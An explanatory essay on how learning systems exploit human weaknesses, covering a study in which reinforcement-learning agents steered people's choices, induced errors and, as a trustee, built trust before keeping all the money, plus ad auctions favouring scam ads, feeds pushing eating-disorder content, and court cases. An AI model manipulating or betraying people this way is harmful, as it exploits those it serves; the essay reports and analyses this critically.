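The researchers first recorded people playing a simple game and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, a reinforcement learning agent, to play against this network, which served as a simulated player. The agent earned a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training ran to hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would have taken far too long with real people. Once trained, the agent played against new volunteers recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

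The simulated player modelled behaviour, but it contained no list of biases and no concept of habit or trust. Its network was also small, with ten memory units for the first game and only three for the game about trust, according to the supplement to Dezfouli and colleagues' paper.

In the first game, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and after each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. It couldn't place more rewards on the target, because it had to place exactly 25 on each square. The researchers trained the simulated player on data from 484 people and then tested the agent on 157 others, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

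Dezfouli and colleagues watched the agent play against simulated players. It first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once the player had settled on that square, the agent placed rewards on the other one, where they would probably go unnoticed. It also began rewarding the target less often, which saved some rewards for later without changing the player's choices much, and did so more often again if the player strayed. If a player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back, the agent put a reward there just after the player had left. By the end it had distributed the rewards equally between the squares, as the rules required, but the player had found far more of them on the target.

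The researchers also trained an agent against an artificial player that learned by Q-learning. This agent got the artificial player to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, but managed only 58 per cent against the model of human players. The agent trained on human data did similarly badly against the artificial player, at 55 per cent. Each agent had evidently found weaknesses specific to its own opponent rather than a general trick.

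The game of two squares comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which launched a competition to compare mathematical models with psychological principles as ways of influencing choice. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe an entry they wrote by hand, based on the idea that people like regularity. Rewards on the target followed a pattern that continued as long as the player kept choosing the target and broke off when the player chose the other square. Players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the figure that Dezfouli and colleagues had reached.

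Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that their algorithm beat every other entry, but the competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the approach based on quantitative models was the most successful. Either way, a good psychological idea can apparently do about as well as machine search in this game, and the agent's result is remarkable because it was achieved without such an idea.

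The handwritten algorithm's results also suggest how much such steering costs people. Players who had divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 of the 50 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The loss is about three cents, but these players were trying to earn as much as they could, and the preference they had acquired led them to earn less.

### Errors on demand, and a betrayal

The second game tested self-restraint. In each of 350 rounds, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar, or hold back if it was one of the rare shapes that made up 10 per cent of the total. The agent was rewarded when people made mistakes, but it could decide only when the rare shapes would appear and received no information about how the person was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated player on data from 770 people and tested the agent on 139.

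People made an average of 9.5 errors when the rare shapes came in random order and 11.7, or 23 per cent more, when the agent chose the order. The agent put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had made more errors, but spaced them out enough that players would not become alert again. The researchers concede that the increase may seem modest, but point out that the agent had very little to work with. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result doesn't cover the least attentive people, who may have been easier to lead into errors.

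The third game most resembles a business deal. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to the agent, which acts as trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, both end the round with 20. If it returns nothing, the investor ends with 10 and the trustee with 30.

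The simulated investor was modeled on the records of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. An agent rewarded for the money it keeps over ten rounds therefore has to give some away to attract larger investments, but every unit it gives away comes out of its profit.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested this agent on 209 people. It made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply. When someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75 per cent of the money to encourage them. In the last round, when it had nothing more to gain from their trust, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Nobody had programmed it to win people's trust and then abuse it. It learned to do so using only a three-unit model of how investors react.

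The researchers trained another agent by the same method but rewarded it for keeping the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Like the profit-seeking agent, it made high repayments early on to build trust, but its different reward led it to keep later repayments in proportion to what people had invested. When 155 people played with it, the gap between the two players' earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking agent.

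### What the researchers specified

In all of these games, the researchers built the agent to steer people, and only its tactics were unprogrammed. In the first two, they also specified the target flaw, a groundless preference in one and a mistake in the other. These experiments therefore can't show that a system with a harmless objective will learn to exploit people. When CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, publicised the study, he described the research as theoretical but called its possible implications "quite staggering".

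The profit-seeking trustee is a partial exception, because its objective was to make money, as a shop's is, and it learned to deceive people without being told to. But the rules of the game favoured deception. The investors' payments were the trustee's only income, the investors couldn't switch to a different trustee, and the game ended after ten rounds. A real shop that cheats its customers may lose them to a competitor, and it can also increase its sales by offering products that people are glad to own. We can't tell from a game played for a few cents how often a shop's software would learn to exploit human weaknesses instead.

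## How advertising systems find the people most easily exploited

An online shop can test its messages only on its visitors, but the software of an advertising platform such as Facebook chooses which of many millions of users will see each advertisement. A fraudster who advertises there doesn't need to know who is easy to fool, because the software may find those people while it looks for users who are likely to click.

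### The auction behind each advertisement

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides Facebook's advertising into two phases. In the first, the advertiser supplies the text and pictures, sets a bid or a budget, and chooses an audience, which can be as broad as all American adults. In the second, called ad delivery, Facebook automatically chooses which users in that audience see the ad. Whenever a space opens up in someone's feed, Facebook holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person.

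The highest bid doesn't always win. Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so a platform earns nothing from a generous bid on an ad that everyone ignores. It therefore predicts how likely this particular person is to respond, and ranks the ads by something like

score = bid × P(click | this user, this ad).

If advertisers pay what they bid, the score is the revenue the platform can expect from showing the ad once. Real auctions are more complicated. According to Ali and colleagues, platforms also spread each budget over time and avoid showing people the same advertiser repeatedly, and they don't publish the exact rules.

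Suppose a shop and a fraudster each bid 2 dollars per click. A typical user clicks on the shop's ad 1 per cent of the time and on the fraudster's ad 0.5 per cent of the time. Another user has clicked on fraudulent ads before, and clicks on them 4 per cent of the time.

| | Shop's score | Fraudster's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2 cents | 1 cent | Shop |
| User who has clicked on frauds | 2 cents | 8 cents | Fraudster |
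| The same user, fraudster's bid halved as a penalty | 2 cents | 4 cents | Fraudster |

The calculation counts a click on a fraudulent ad the same as a click on an ad for shoes. Each further click on the fraudster's ads raises the estimate for that user, so those ads appear in the user's feed more often.

The penalty in the last row protects some users. With it, the fraudster wins only users who click on frauds more than 2 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent without it. Users between those rates now see the shop's ad, but the most susceptible still see the fraud. To keep the fraud away from the user in the table, the platform would have to cut the fraudster's bid by more than three quarters.

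A penalty can also raise the platform's income from each victim. In many advertising auctions, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Without the penalty, the fraudster pays 50 cents a click, which at a click rate of 4 per cent matches the shop's 2 cents per showing. When only half his bid counts, he has to pay a dollar a click.

Facebook lets advertisers pay for sales as well as clicks, and a small piece of tracking code on the advertiser's website can report who bought something. A fraudster who used this option would be telling the platform which users had sent him money. Two people who click equally often would then get different scores if only one of them pays, so the software would be selecting likely victims even though its objective was still sales. The fraudster could also upload a list of earlier victims and ask for a "lookalike audience", which Facebook builds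 by identifying what the people on the list have in common and finding others who share it.

### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Meta staff noted in internal documents that users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the company's personalisation system tries to match ads to people's interests. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the documents in November 2025, but gave no figure for how many more scam ads these users see.

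In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another document from late 2024 estimated the revenue from them at about 7 billion dollars a year. Together, the two estimates imply that Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time it showed such an ad. At that rate, a million showings would cost a fraudster about 1,300 dollars, and the fraudster could take many times that from a single victim.

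Meta also projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or 16 billion dollars, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category is broader than fraud because it includes illegal online casinos and banned medical products, and some of their customers presumably know what they are buying.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the estimate of 10.1 per cent "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in eighteen months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* quotes a statement in which the company said the documents focused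 on its efforts to assess the problem and left out much of what it had done about it.

A fall in reports may not mean a fall in scams, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but someone who gets no answer after reporting a message may not bother to report an ad.

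The fraudsters wrote the ads, and Meta's system learned which users respond to them. Nothing in Horwitz's reporting suggests that anyone at Meta set the system to look for easy victims. But managers decided how much fraud to allow into the ad auction, and they knew a good deal about the fraud they were allowing.

One such decision, according to the documents, was to ban an advertiser only if Meta's automated systems estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Meta charged suspects below that threshold more to win an auction, a practice its staff called "penalty bids". If Meta could only ban advertisers or ignore them, the threshold would suit a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

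Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in the months after the change, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The programme therefore probably reduced the number of scam ads. But if Meta's auction resembles the one in the table, the remaining scam ads would have gone mainly to the people most likely to respond.

Managers also considered the cost of doing more to stop scam ads. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about 135 million dollars. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to another document, from November 2024, the 3.5 billion dollars that Meta earned every six months from scam ads carrying a higher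 legal risk was almost certainly more than the possible regulatory penalties.

A month later, Horwitz and Tham reported on Meta's Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back up to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and denied that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had ordered its closure. The episode suggests that staff could protect susceptible users without changing the personalisation system, by keeping more fraudulent ads out of the auction. Once staff had written down that users who clicked on scam ads were shown more of them, Meta was knowingly accepting that result for as long as it left that part of the system unchanged.

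### What outsiders have measured

Leaks on this scale are rare, so researchers usually work with what an ordinary advertiser or user can see. In 2019, Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and compared who saw different ads targeted at the same audience.

Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was more than 80 per cent male, and cosmetics ads could reach one that was more than 90 per cent female. The team's ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while its ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 per cent female.

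To test whether this sorting depended on users' reactions, the researchers made their pictures more than 98 per cent transparent. People saw the same blank white square in every ad, but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Since users couldn't tell the ads apart, Facebook had evidently classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

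The experiments with bodybuilding ads show only that ad delivery can sort people by a trait the advertiser never mentioned, in this case sex. They don't show that it steers scams toward vulnerable people. They are also seven years old, and Facebook has since built systems to reduce such skews for some kinds of ads, according to *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023).

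Their own study comes closer to measuring exploitation, because it recorded who received bad ads. Between November 2021 and September 2022, 132 American Facebook users each let a browser extension collect the ads they saw on their computers for three months. Researchers and trained assistants sorted 32,587 of these ads by hand, visiting the advertised websites and reading reviews to decide whether an ad was deceptive. Participants disliked about 49 per cent of the deceptive ads they rated, compared with 29 per cent of ads for everyday products.

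The team counted four groups of ads as problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that seemed to break Facebook's rules, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Together these made up 12 per cent of the ads the average participant saw. But 36 of the 132 participants received 80 per cent of all showings of deceptive ads, while the same share of ads for everyday products was spread across 60 people. The share of problematic ads was also 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

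Advertisers caused some of this themselves. They included older people in the audiences for deceptive ads and clickbait more often than in those for everyday products. But they left 22 per cent of the problematic ads at Facebook's default audience, which was all adults in the United States. Among ads with this setting, a gap of 7.7 points between older and younger participants remained. Clickbait accounted for more than half of it, and the difference for deceptive ads was too small to distinguish from chance.

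Within this untargeted group, the share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants than for others, although there was no clear difference across all ads. Only 16 participants were Hispanic, and the study made many such comparisons, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Price could also explain part of the age gap. In the 2019 experiments, the audience for ads with very low budgets was more than 55 per cent male, while the audience for the same ads with high budgets was less than 45 per cent male. Other advertisers probably competed harder for women, so the cheap ads went to men. If respectable companies compete less for older people, clickbait advertisers could reach them cheaply even if older people are no more inclined to click. The researchers couldn't see what the advertisers in the later study had paid. Older people would get more clickbait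 under either explanation, but the software would be finding a weakness only if they were more inclined to click.

### Conditions that no one recorded

Companies can also deliberately look for customers in a particular condition. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant, and used the pattern to score other customers. Target then sent those with high scores booklets about products such as diapers. Newspapers reported this in 2012. Calo's warning about firms that detect people's weak moments appeared two years later in "Digital Market Manipulation", which Zard credits with raising the concern early.

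Target needed people to decide that pregnancy was worth detecting, and examples of customers known to be pregnant. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how a model can come to detect a condition without either. The model may have no field for depression, youth or addiction, but people in these situations behave differently, and the differences can help it predict what they will click on or buy.

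An invented example shows how weak clues add up. Suppose that 2 per cent of a betting site's customers are addicted to gambling. Compared with other customers, they are five times as likely to log in after three in the morning, four times as likely to raise their stakes after a loss and five times as likely to deposit money several times in a day. If these habits are otherwise unrelated, the odds that a customer with all three is addicted are

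(2 / 98) × 5 × 4 × 5 ≈ 2.04,

which corresponds to a probability of about 67 per cent.

A model that predicts who will accept a bonus offer doesn't have to do this calculation. But if addicted customers accept more often, training will favour any combination of inputs that identifies them. In a neural network, this could be a number in an intermediate layer that is high for customers with all three habits and low for everyone else. This number would work as an addiction score, although nobody had asked for one or named it.

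Depression can also show up in phone data. Strümke and colleagues mention irregular sleep, reduced physical activity and expressions of hopelessness in messages. They also cite researchers who inferred demographic characteristics from phone sensors. A fourteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth may therefore still be recognisable, because she uses her phone like other fourteen-year-olds.

Predictions of mental health from online behaviour are often poor by medical standards. Strümke and colleagues report that the models tend to do badly outside the data they were trained on, and that other researchers have warned against using them for clinical decisions. But an advertiser can tolerate far more error than a doctor. Even if nine out of ten people the software picks are healthy, the advertiser loses almost nothing by showing them the ad, and the tenth may buy enough to cover the cost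 of reaching all ten.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci illustrated the danger with tickets to Las Vegas. She suggested that software that learns from past buyers might pick out people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, when they are prone to overspending and gambling. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 users are in this state, and 5 per cent of them would buy a ticket if they saw the ad, compared with 0.5 per cent of everyone else. If everyone saw it, 50 of these users and 495 others would buy tickets, so an analyst who looked at the customers would see mostly ordinary tourists. But if the advertiser could afford to reach only 1,000 people, and the data separated the two groups perfectly, the best audience would be the 1,000 entering a manic phase, because they would buy 50 tickets, while 1,000 of the others would buy five.

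This travel company example is hypothetical, but part of it has clinical support. Strümke and colleagues cite a study in which compulsive buying was frequent among bipolar patients in a manic phase. It is less certain that software can recognise the phase in time, since they note that passing states of mind have been harder to detect from such data than lasting traits.

### Finding out what a model has encoded

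An auditor can't simply look for a database field called "mania", because there isn't one. Strümke and colleagues therefore set out four questions that detection methods should answer about a suspect model.

They begin with whether the training data contain enough information about the vulnerability. A model can't create information that its data lack. In mathematical terms, if V is the vulnerability,

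I(V; model's output) ≤ I(V; data),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the data reveal nothing about mania, neither can the model. This test will seldom clear a large platform, though, because its data reveal something about almost everything.

An auditor could test whether a model that selects likely buyers disproportionately selects vulnerable people. One test is to run the model on people with low impulse control and on a comparison group, then see whether it selects a larger share of the first group. Another is to train a second model to recognise low impulse control and check whether the two models select the same people.

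An auditor can also look inside a neural network. The third question is whether its internal numbers separate people with the condition from people without it, which would suggest that the network has learned to represent the condition. The fourth is whether the model relies heavily on inputs that a psychologist would associate with the vulnerability.

A positive result on any of these four tests would be a reason for suspicion but not proof. A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, and a model that selects impulsive people more often may be responding to something correlated with impulsiveness, such as youth. The tests also don't measure whether anyone was harmed.

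Existing tools for making algorithms fair offer too little protection against the abuse of vulnerabilities, as *Explainability for identification of vulnerable groups in machine learning models* (2022) argued. Strümke and colleagues explain that these tools need a list of the features that identify the protected group. The law supplies one for some groups, but psychiatry has none for many mental conditions. The usual corrections also work best for small differences between groups, so they would fail when most of the people a model selects are vulnerable.

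Most of the tests are hard to run because they need data on people with known conditions. Strümke and colleagues consider such data too dangerous to collect and store, even for this purpose, and suggest trying artificial data instead. They have not been able to test their proposals because no suitable data exist. Outside researchers also can't inspect a company's models without permission, so in practice only regulators could demand access.

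### A gambler and his bookmaker

Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online bookmaker, had to disclose some of its models when a former customer sued it. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes several of them. One predicted which customers who bet on sports outside matches would also bet during them, so the marketing team knew whom to encourage. Others flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" in a particular game so the company could improve its offers to them.

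Addiction shows up in betting data as abnormally high activity. A model built to find keen customers will therefore also find addicted ones, along with rich enthusiasts who can afford their losses. In this case, though, people chose the category of keen customers and decided to reward it.

The customer, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler until early 2019. He said the company had tracked him with cookies, built a profile of him and sent him personalised marketing that fed his compulsion, making him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK's data protection regulator had already reprimanded one of the companies behind the brand in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully.

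The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025 after a five-day trial (11KBW, 2025). Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked the buttons that signalled consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his consent did not meet the legal standard. She also found that the company was running a substantial risk of marketing to problem gamblers.

The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in April 2026, holding in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) that the test of consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer clearly signalled agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what the customer was actually thinking, and whether he was vulnerable is irrelevant to this test. The company and the regulator had conceded that a gambling problem could matter if the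 company knew or should have known about it, but the judges rejected that concession. They also held that the trial judge had been wrong to treat the company's profiling of RTM for marketing as necessarily unlawful, according to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), and they sent the case back to the High Court.

The case therefore can't be cited as a finding that the bookmaker unlawfully exploited an addict. It also didn't establish that the marketing made RTM gamble more, because the trial judge had postponed questions of compensation until liability was decided. Other laws may still apply to the company's intentions or the effects of its models, but the law of consent now treats a ticked box from an addicted customer the same as one from anyone else, so it gives a bookmaker no reason to find out which of its most active customers are ill.

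## What feeds show to people who are already at risk

### How a pause becomes a signal

A video feed can learn from someone who merely stops scrolling, whereas a betting site can learn only from customers who place bets. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) lists pauses, replays, swipe speed, likes and comments among the signals that shape TikTok's recommendations. The average video lasts about 30 seconds, so an hour of viewing can produce more than a hundred such signals.

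Suppose a student recovering from anorexia comes across a video in which a very thin woman measures her waist. The student is horrified but watches to the end, so the log contains the same entry as if she had enjoyed it. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell and colleagues interviewed 17 young British adults with experience of eating disorders. They named one of their themes "Morbid Curiosity". Another, "View One, See More", covers people who watched a single video and then found it hard to escape more of the same.

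Arithmetic can produce that result. Many recommender systems give each viewer and each video a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combine the two lists to predict how much of the video the viewer will watch. With only two numbers each, u for the viewer and v for the video, the calculation is

predicted share = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

After each video, the system corrects the viewer's numbers:

new u = u + α × (actual share − predicted share) × v.

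Suppose the student starts at (0.5, 0.1) and the waist video is at (0, 1), so the system predicts she will watch 10 per cent of it. She watches all of it. With α = 0.5, her second number rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The predicted share for a video about fasting, at (0.2, 0.9), rises from 19 per cent to about 60 per cent, overtaking a piano lesson at (1, 0), which stays at 50 per cent. Real systems use much longer lists of numbers, and watching one video would rarely change them this much.

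Training sets the numbers according to who watched what, without anyone having to label the second one "dieting", so videos with the same audience end up with similar numbers. This is a problem for people trying to recover from an eating disorder, because videos about recovery and videos that promote the disorder appeal to many of the same viewers. Golbeck found that looking at recovery posts on Pinterest led to recommendations that reinforced the disorder.

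TikTok feeds show a similar pattern. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of viewing by 42 people with eating disorders. Those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting the disorder. The correlation was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match), or 0.81 after adjusting for how much TikTok they watched. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this the recommender caused. About a quarter of the videos they identified carried hashtags of both kinds, and in a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained material that reinforced the disorder. A student who searched for help could therefore find harmful videos even without a recommender.

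### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reprints an October 2025 Reuters report on an internal Meta study. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually sampled what the teenagers had seen on Instagram over three months.

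They looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating. It made up 10.5 per cent of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3 per cent for the rest. If everyone saw the same number of posts, these teenagers, a fifth of the sample, received about 43 per cent of all such content.

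The same 223 teenagers also saw more posts that Meta classifies under headings such as "risky behavior" and "suffering". These accounted for 27 per cent of what they saw, compared with 13.6 per cent for the others.

Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether this material made teenagers feel bad about themselves or whether teenagers who already felt that way were looking for it. They also asked people how they felt after using Instagram, so if the posts made teenagers unhappy, those who saw the most would be more likely to be in the unhappy group, even if they had been content before. The study therefore can't show that Instagram picked out teenagers who were already vulnerable.

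Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, was more confident. She called its method robust and said the study supported the idea that Instagram profiles teenagers with psychological vulnerabilities and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than searches. That makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, although teenagers can also choose to see such posts by following accounts that share them.

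Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research proved the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

The study also found that Meta's screening tools missed 98.5 per cent of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Engineers had built the tools to catch content that violated the rules, and most of this content did not.

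Meta very likely knew about the general problem. Its researchers had already warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page could send users deep into harmful content, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

### The TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty with Meta's survey question by starting from a diagnosis. The study analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people.

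According to a passage quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, patients' feeds delivered 146 per cent more videos about appearance, 142 per cent more about exercise and 335 per cent more about dieting. They also delivered 4,343 per cent more "toxic" videos, which resemble pro-anorexia material, or about 44 times as many.

Even 44 times as many toxic videos could be a small share of a patient's feed. If they made up one in 10,000 of the videos that healthy people saw, they would still be less than half a per cent of what a patient saw. *Blurring the Boundaries*, which used a wider set of hashtags, gives an idea of the real amounts. Patients received an average of 39 videos promoting eating disorders a month, out of nearly 5,900, but half of the patients received 13 or fewer, or about one every two days at most. In the most extreme feed, a fifth of the videos promoted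 eating disorders.

Griffiths and his co-authors also compared what patients and healthy people liked. Patients were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them, so likes do not seem to explain the difference between the feeds. In the later review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the recommender was responding to passive signals such as watch time.

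That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Patients may also have searched for these videos or followed the people who made them. Researchers also disagree about which signals affect recommendations most. According to *AutoLike* (2025), an analysis of real TikTok data found that 30 to 50 per cent of recommendations were personalised, and that liking and following had the strongest effect. Other researchers have concluded that watch time matters most.

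The 2024 study linked stronger biases in people's feeds to more severe symptoms. *Blurring the Boundaries*, by Griffiths and colleagues, found no such link, either for recovery videos or for those promoting the disorder. But with 42 participants, it could reliably detect only fairly strong correlations, so it could easily have missed a small effect on symptoms.

### What test accounts can and can't show

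A researcher can test a feed without involving a patient by opening a new account and controlling everything it does. If the feed shows more videos about despair after the researcher lingers on a few, the system must have responded to the lingering, since there is no patient whose illness or feelings could explain the change.

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal investigated TikTok with more than a hundred automated accounts and found that watch time played a central role in its recommendations (*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, 2025). A year later, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, created TikTok accounts for fictional teenagers in four countries and "liked" videos about self-harm and eating disorders. It concluded that TikTok was promoting such videos to vulnerable teenagers (*TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide*,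 The Star, 2022). Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram users who showed an interest in getting thin received recommendations for accounts that openly promoted anorexia, some with goal weights as low as 77 pounds.

Recommendation software treats a like on a self-harm video as a request for more, so Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, used accounts that never liked or followed anything. They ran 30 new TikTok accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, and a language model classified each video as about mental health or not.

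Ten accounts watched every mental-health video for about 25 extra seconds and skipped the others after about seven seconds. Ten did the reverse, and ten neutral accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. Mental-health videos soon made up about 45 per cent of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, or 18 videos a day. The share was 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 16 to 20 per cent for the neutral accounts.

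The opening search hardly affected these totals, but it did change the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress received more harmful ones. But accounts that had searched for help also received harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

Jamie and colleagues attribute the videos that kept arriving in the other accounts to the first day's search. Their experiment can't establish this, because all 30 accounts had searched. Such videos might also make up 11 to 20 per cent of the feed of an account that never searched for anything, especially as the category includes coping strategies and psychological well-being in general. Their classification of harmful videos was only moderately accurate when they checked it against a person's judgement on 100 videos. The gap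 between the group at 45 per cent and the other groups is more trustworthy, since the same errors probably affected them all.

Simulated users are much more consistent than real ones. A lonely teenager might watch one sad video to the end, laugh at the next three and then answer a message from a friend. Test accounts can show that TikTok's system reacts to 25 extra seconds of viewing, but not how many teenagers watch the way the accounts do, or how those teenagers feel afterwards.

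*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audit results also go out of date quickly and can be hard to repeat. For example, in one 2025 audit, accounts registered as 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than accounts of older users, but in another from that year, accounts registered as minors and as adults were shown it at nearly identical rates.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

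Molly Russell, a schoolgirl from Harrow in London, was 14 when she died in November 2017. She had seen thousands of images that depicted or promoted self-harm and suicide. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, had evidence of what a real child had seen, which test accounts cannot provide.

According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety*, Walker found that Molly had become depressed and that this had worsened into a depressive illness. She had signed up to a number of sites herself, but he found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which the platforms had selected without her request. He thought these periods were likely to have had a negative effect on her.

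Walker said it would not be safe to record her death as suicide. According to the Good Law Project, he concluded that she had died by harming herself while suffering from both depression and "the negative effects of online content".

In October 2022, the coroner sent a report on preventing future deaths to the British government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists the recipients). According to BBC's *Molly Russell*, he made six recommendations, including separate platforms for adults and children and a review of the algorithms that sites use.

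The inquest is strong evidence that recommended material reached a depressed child and that it harmed her. It can't establish how often this happens, or what would have happened if the platforms had shown her only what she asked for. Walker treated her depression and the material as acting together, and did not say that the material had caused the depression.

### Who starts it, the person or the system?

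A person with an eating disorder may see more dieting videos because she looks for them, because the system supplies them, or because each reinforces the other. Pruccoli and colleagues surveyed 78 young people at an Italian eating disorder centre, and 43 per cent said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content that presented eating disorders as a lifestyle. But the 59 per cent who said TikTok had lowered their self-esteem were more likely than the others to have searched for and browsed dieting and recovery videos, which gives some support to the idea that people look for the material.

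A small calculation shows why mutual reinforcement is so hard to untangle. Suppose that something adds ten dieting videos a week to a viewer's feed, and that for every ten she sees, she lingers on four. If the system responds to each of these with two more videos, she gets another eight, then 6.4, and so on. The total is

10 / (1 − 0.4 × 2) = 50.

If the system added only one video each time she lingered, the total would be about 17. If she never lingered, or if the system ignored her lingering, the total would stay at ten. The 40 extra videos therefore depend on both her attention and the system's response, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of them she caused.

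The three explanations lead to different predictions, though. To help test them, TikTok or Instagram could stop counting pauses on dieting videos for a randomly chosen group of users.

| Explanation | What changes first | If the system ignores pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The person seeks the videos | Her symptoms worsen, then she searches more | She still finds them, and her symptoms stay much the same |
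| The system supplies them | The feed changes, then her symptoms worsen | She sees fewer, and her symptoms ease |
| Each reinforces the other | Each tends to rise after the other | She sees fewer, and the benefit grows over time |

Without such an experiment, researchers can follow people over time. They would need to know whether each video came from a search, a followed account or a recommendation, how long the person watched it, and how the person was doing before and after. They would also have to compare each person with themselves at other times. A woman who always watches more dieting videos than her friends may have been ill for years, so researchers would learn more by checking whether she gets worse after weeks when she watches more than usual.

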